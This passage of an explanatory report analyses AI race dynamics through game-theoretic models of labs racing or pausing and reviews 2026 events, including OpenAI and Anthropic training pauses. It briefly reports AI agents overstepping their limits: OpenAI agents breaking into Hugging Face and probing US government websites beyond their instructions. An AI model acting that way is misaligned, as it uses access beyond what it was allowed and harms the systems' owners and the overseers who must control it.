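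About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws of *a* should have been positive, and 1,942 of those runs, or roughly 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Among the 1,500 or so runs with a negative *a*, between 5 and 6 percent did. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the outcome depends on whether *a* is positive, but they provide no evidence about whether it is positive in reality.

The top of the range comes from Eth and Davidson's work, by way of several guesses. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automation makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

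0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research. That may be reasonable for a year or so, but the model uses the same value of *a* for 20 years. And the calculation gives the gap's yearly growth directly, whereas the model multiplies *a* by the gap to get that growth. The calculated result equals *a* only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

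Nobody has measured *a* yet. The time it takes rivals to match the best AI models has not grown steadily since 2022, but this is only weak evidence that *a* isn't positive yet, because AI did very little AI research for most of that period. Even a positive *a* might not stay positive, since a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a large but limited size instead of growing forever.

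#### Acting late

Sytsma also tested attempts to stop the leader after its income reaches five times the follower's. The stronger of two policies combines limits on advanced chips with measures that make it harder to turn income into new hardware. At its highest intensity, this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs in which *a* was negative, but in only 12 percent of those in which *a* was positive. When it failed in the positive runs, it delayed the gap by little more than a year on average. Starting earlier raised the success rate in those runs to about 25 percent.

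In the model, the follower can only invest, copy and restrict. A real government that had tried all three and was still falling further behind every year could also consider war, sabotage or an alliance against the leader, which the model leaves out.

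## What racers do when they believe only first place counts

Nobody knows yet whether a lead in AI will help the leader get further ahead, but labs and governments still have to decide how fast to go based on what they believe the winner will get. Those beliefs can start a race even when they are false. Fear of a German bomb drove the early Manhattan Project, although Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Structural biologists likewise expect to lose several times as many citations by finishing second as they actually do.

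### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs are building the same powerful AI, and finishing first is worth 100. Each lab can either go slowly or race. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of finishing first. If only one races, it finishes first 80 percent of the time. Racing means skipping safety work, so each lab that races adds a 15 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

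If second place is worth nothing, a lab whose rival goes slowly gets, on average, 50 by going slowly too and 0.85 × 80 = 68 by racing. If the rival races, the lab gets 0.85 × 20 = 17 by going slowly and 0.85 × 0.85 × 50 = 36 by racing. Racing is better whatever the rival does, but if both labs race, each gets 36 instead of 50, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of a disaster is then 28 percent.

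The last column of the table shows what changes if second place pays 80.

| What the two labs do | Lab's average payoff if second place pays 0 | If second place pays 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 50 | 90 |
| The lab races and its rival goes slowly | 68 | 82 |
| The lab goes slowly and its rival races | 17 | 71 |
| Both race | 36 | 65 |

Going slowly is now better whatever the rival does. Racing still makes first place more likely, but first place is worth only 20 more than second, and a disaster would leave the lab with neither.

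If second place is worth *S*, a lab with a slow rival gets 50 + 0.5*S* by going slowly and 68 + 0.17*S* by racing, so it gains by racing only if *S* is below about 55. If the rival races, the lab gains by racing only if *S* is below 60. Between 55 and 60, each lab does best by copying the other, so both going slowly and both racing are stable outcomes. Which one happens depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

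Suppose second place is worth 80, but both labs believe it is worth nothing. They race, and each gets 65 instead of 90. Neither would discover the mistake by watching its rival, because a rival that races seems to confirm that only first place counts. If only one lab is mistaken, the other still does best by going slowly, and the chance of a disaster is 15 percent. But if second place is worth 58, one mistaken lab is enough to make the other race too.

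The belief also changes how much danger a lab will accept. If second place is worthless, a lab with a slow rival gains by racing as long as racing adds less than a 37.5 percent risk of disaster. If second place is worth 80, the limit is about 6 percent. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. In this game, an official who believed second place was worthless could accept such a risk without being reckless.

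### Skill, rivals and information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman produced the first formal model of this kind of race in 2016, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Each team in the model has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a level of caution, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's *s* is also the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a share of that, *b*, to each loser.

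Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the best team is ahead of the next by *d*. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the second team can just overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, and would get about *s* − *d* by doing so. If it stays behind, it gets *bs*. The leader is therefore safe from a challenge only if it chooses caution no higher than

*d*/(1 − *b*).

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can set its caution as high as 0.2 if second place is worthless, and as high as 0.4 if second place is worth half as much as first. The table applies these rules to teams whose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

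| Average chance of disaster | No team knows anyone's skill, even its own | Every team knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, second place worthless | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, second place worthless | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, second place worth half | 0% | 42% |

In the model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are then usually closer together. Information about the teams' relative positions also adds danger, because teams that know they are nearly level cut their caution to almost nothing. This is worrying for AI, since public benchmarks show the leading American labs that they are nearly level. But the model may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that all caution slows a team down, whereas some safety work also makes a product more reliable.

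### When a disaster is worse than losing

In both the two-lab game and the 2016 model, a disaster is no worse than coming second, which is worth nothing. A government that expected a disaster to kill its citizens would consider it worse than losing the race. Roussel and colleagues therefore let the harm from a disaster exceed the value of winning. In their game, two countries, one of them ahead, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work) or pause. They set the risk from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers.

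The same change to the two-lab game shows how their argument works. Second place is again worth nothing, but each lab now loses *D* in a disaster instead of getting nothing.

- If *D* is below 120, racing is better whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues call this case "preemption".
- If *D* is between 120 and 150, each lab wants to go slowly if its rival does and to race if its rival does. They call this "trust".
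- If *D* is above 150, going slowly is better even against a racing rival. They call this "safe harmony".

Their fourth case, "subversion", arises only when one country is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. All four cases can arise even if the winner takes everything. But when the winner's advantage is smaller, a disaster doesn't have to be as severe to make a joint pause stable.

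Roussel and colleagues argue that countries are moving towards a pause because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. But a poll is weak evidence of how a government weighs disaster against losing to a rival. Two of the paper's seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which ran that poll and campaigns for a ban.

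A lab can race even when it expects a net loss from racing. If *D* is 140, a lab that expects its rival to race loses about 3 on average by racing and 4 by going slowly, so it races, although both labs would get 50 if both went slowly.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same behaviour in a model of firms that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, some of it shifts from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of that critical size and lowers it on the other. A limit on computing power could therefore make AI safer in one market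 and more dangerous in another.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Labs would hurry somewhat even without a prize for coming first, because they want their profits sooner and other people bear most of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives. The model follows three labs from when AI automates the engineering side of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that devotes more gets there sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but it has less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

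In Gan's main example, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, but who wins depends only loosely on who arrives first. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

Gan adds up each month's risk of catastrophe to get a total called cumulative hazard. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers this total by at least

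*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, the first term is 0.75 percentage points and the second is 7.5, for a total of about 8.3. If one rule set the pace for every lab, the labs would accept a month's delay for a reduction in danger of only *r*, or 0.25 points, because they would count all of the danger instead of each counting a third, and no lab could gain on another by hurrying.

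| | Time to get through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Same labs, but the prize ignores speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for every lab | 69 months | 6% |

When racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a common rule would lower that chance by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. This share depends on the order of the steps. If each lab first takes into account all the danger it creates, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and then removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the average is 44 percent.

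The 18 months and the 75 percent are also inputs to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *κ* so that the labs would race at the speed in that scenario. That choice makes the contest account for any speed the other motives don't explain, so the model can't show that real labs are responding to a prize.

How risk changes with the value of arriving early is more informative. If arriving early mattered half as much, the labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. Labs act on their own estimate of this value, so persuading them that they had overestimated it would have the same effect as changing the market so that arriving early mattered less.

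#### Where the models disagree

Researchers disagree about whether fear of a disaster slows anybody down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats a catastrophe as equally bad for both sides whoever causes it, so the risk cancels out when a country compares being first with being second. That leaves only the fear of coming second, and the paper predicts an arms race. Roussel and colleagues instead compare racing with pausing, and the risk doesn't cancel because a pause makes a disaster less likely. A country that is sure its rival will build the dangerous system regardless is right to compare first with second, but if the rival might stop too, the right comparison is between racing and pausing. *Strategic Preemption* also assumes that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the second militarily and economically, which is the least certain step in the argument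 for a winner-take-all race.

The models also give different results on whether information makes a race safer. Knowing rivals' skill makes the 2016 race more dangerous, and Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty about the technology widens the range in which a pause makes sense. By contrast, Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slow pace. These results are compatible, because knowing a rival's strength may tempt a lab to cut corners, while seeing how fast the rival is going lets the lab check that an agreement is holding.

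In one version of Gan's model, where each extra lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs can become more cautious and slow down as their number grows. Total risk still rises as labs are added in every case Gan calculated, which agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the problem much as these models do. The signers said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone together.

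OpenAI slowed down alone anyway. On August 7 it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and was pausing some work on the model (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

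OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place because of the slowdown. By September 11 it had launched Astra, which used so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

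OpenAI paused training again later that month, after disclosing that agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later said that training had resumed on October 1. In the week OpenAI announced the pause, President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot".

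On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model suggests the accord might achieve less than it seems to, because safer AI makes speed less dangerous and so leads labs to race faster. In the model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs didn't speed up.

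#### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called for a slowdown because AI was speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it too had delayed its next model, putting off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people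 intend. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagreed. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one training run, but most of the research that leads to more capable AI continues.

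The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

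Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise almost absurdly small. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach superintelligence after it begins improving itself, so the waits would add up to 84 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished a training run and be using its computers for the later stages anyway. Another commenter replies that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

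If the AI Futures Project is right, the delay also set Anthropic's own progress back by only three days, so the company kept nearly all of its lead. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic don't think a few weeks will decide the race, but weak evidence that either would give up a lead it thought mattered. Investors didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

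### Slowing down alone

Both companies want rivals to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also thinks a careful company can influence others while staying in the race. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice.

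A third commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the most careful lab builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if any other lab does. If the most careful lab drops out, the chance of a good outcome then seems to fall by 20 percentage points.

It would do so only if the careful lab were certain to win. If it is one of three equal labs, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. The overall chance of success is then about 67 percent with the careful lab in the race and 60 percent without it, so staying in adds about 7 points rather than 20. If its presence makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance of success by more than 7 points, the world would be better off without it. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

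Each lab can also think it is the careful one. A lab that expects a rival's victory to end badly will place little value on coming second, even if second place would be very profitable. In the two-lab game, that is enough to make racing the better choice. Two labs that distrust each other's safety work can therefore end up in a winner-take-all race even if neither cares about market share.

The objection is strongest against stopping completely. In Gan's model, if one lab cuts its research to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But the slow lab arrives about four years after the others, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. A lab that slows only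 to 10 percent arrives about ten months late and keeps a 19 percent chance of winning, but the risk of catastrophe falls only to 68 percent.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American labs would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home can't be enough. The plan depends on how China would respond, which nobody knows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fear of a rival's dominance is as good a reason for an agreement as for a race, because an agreement would also prevent that dominance.

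A common rule would remove much of the problem between companies, because labs that slow down equally keep their positions. But a lab that secretly broke the rule would still gain, so someone has to check compliance. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, and Amodei wants governments to require the same of other labs. He warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also called for collective action among the labs, backed by government measures to change their incentives.
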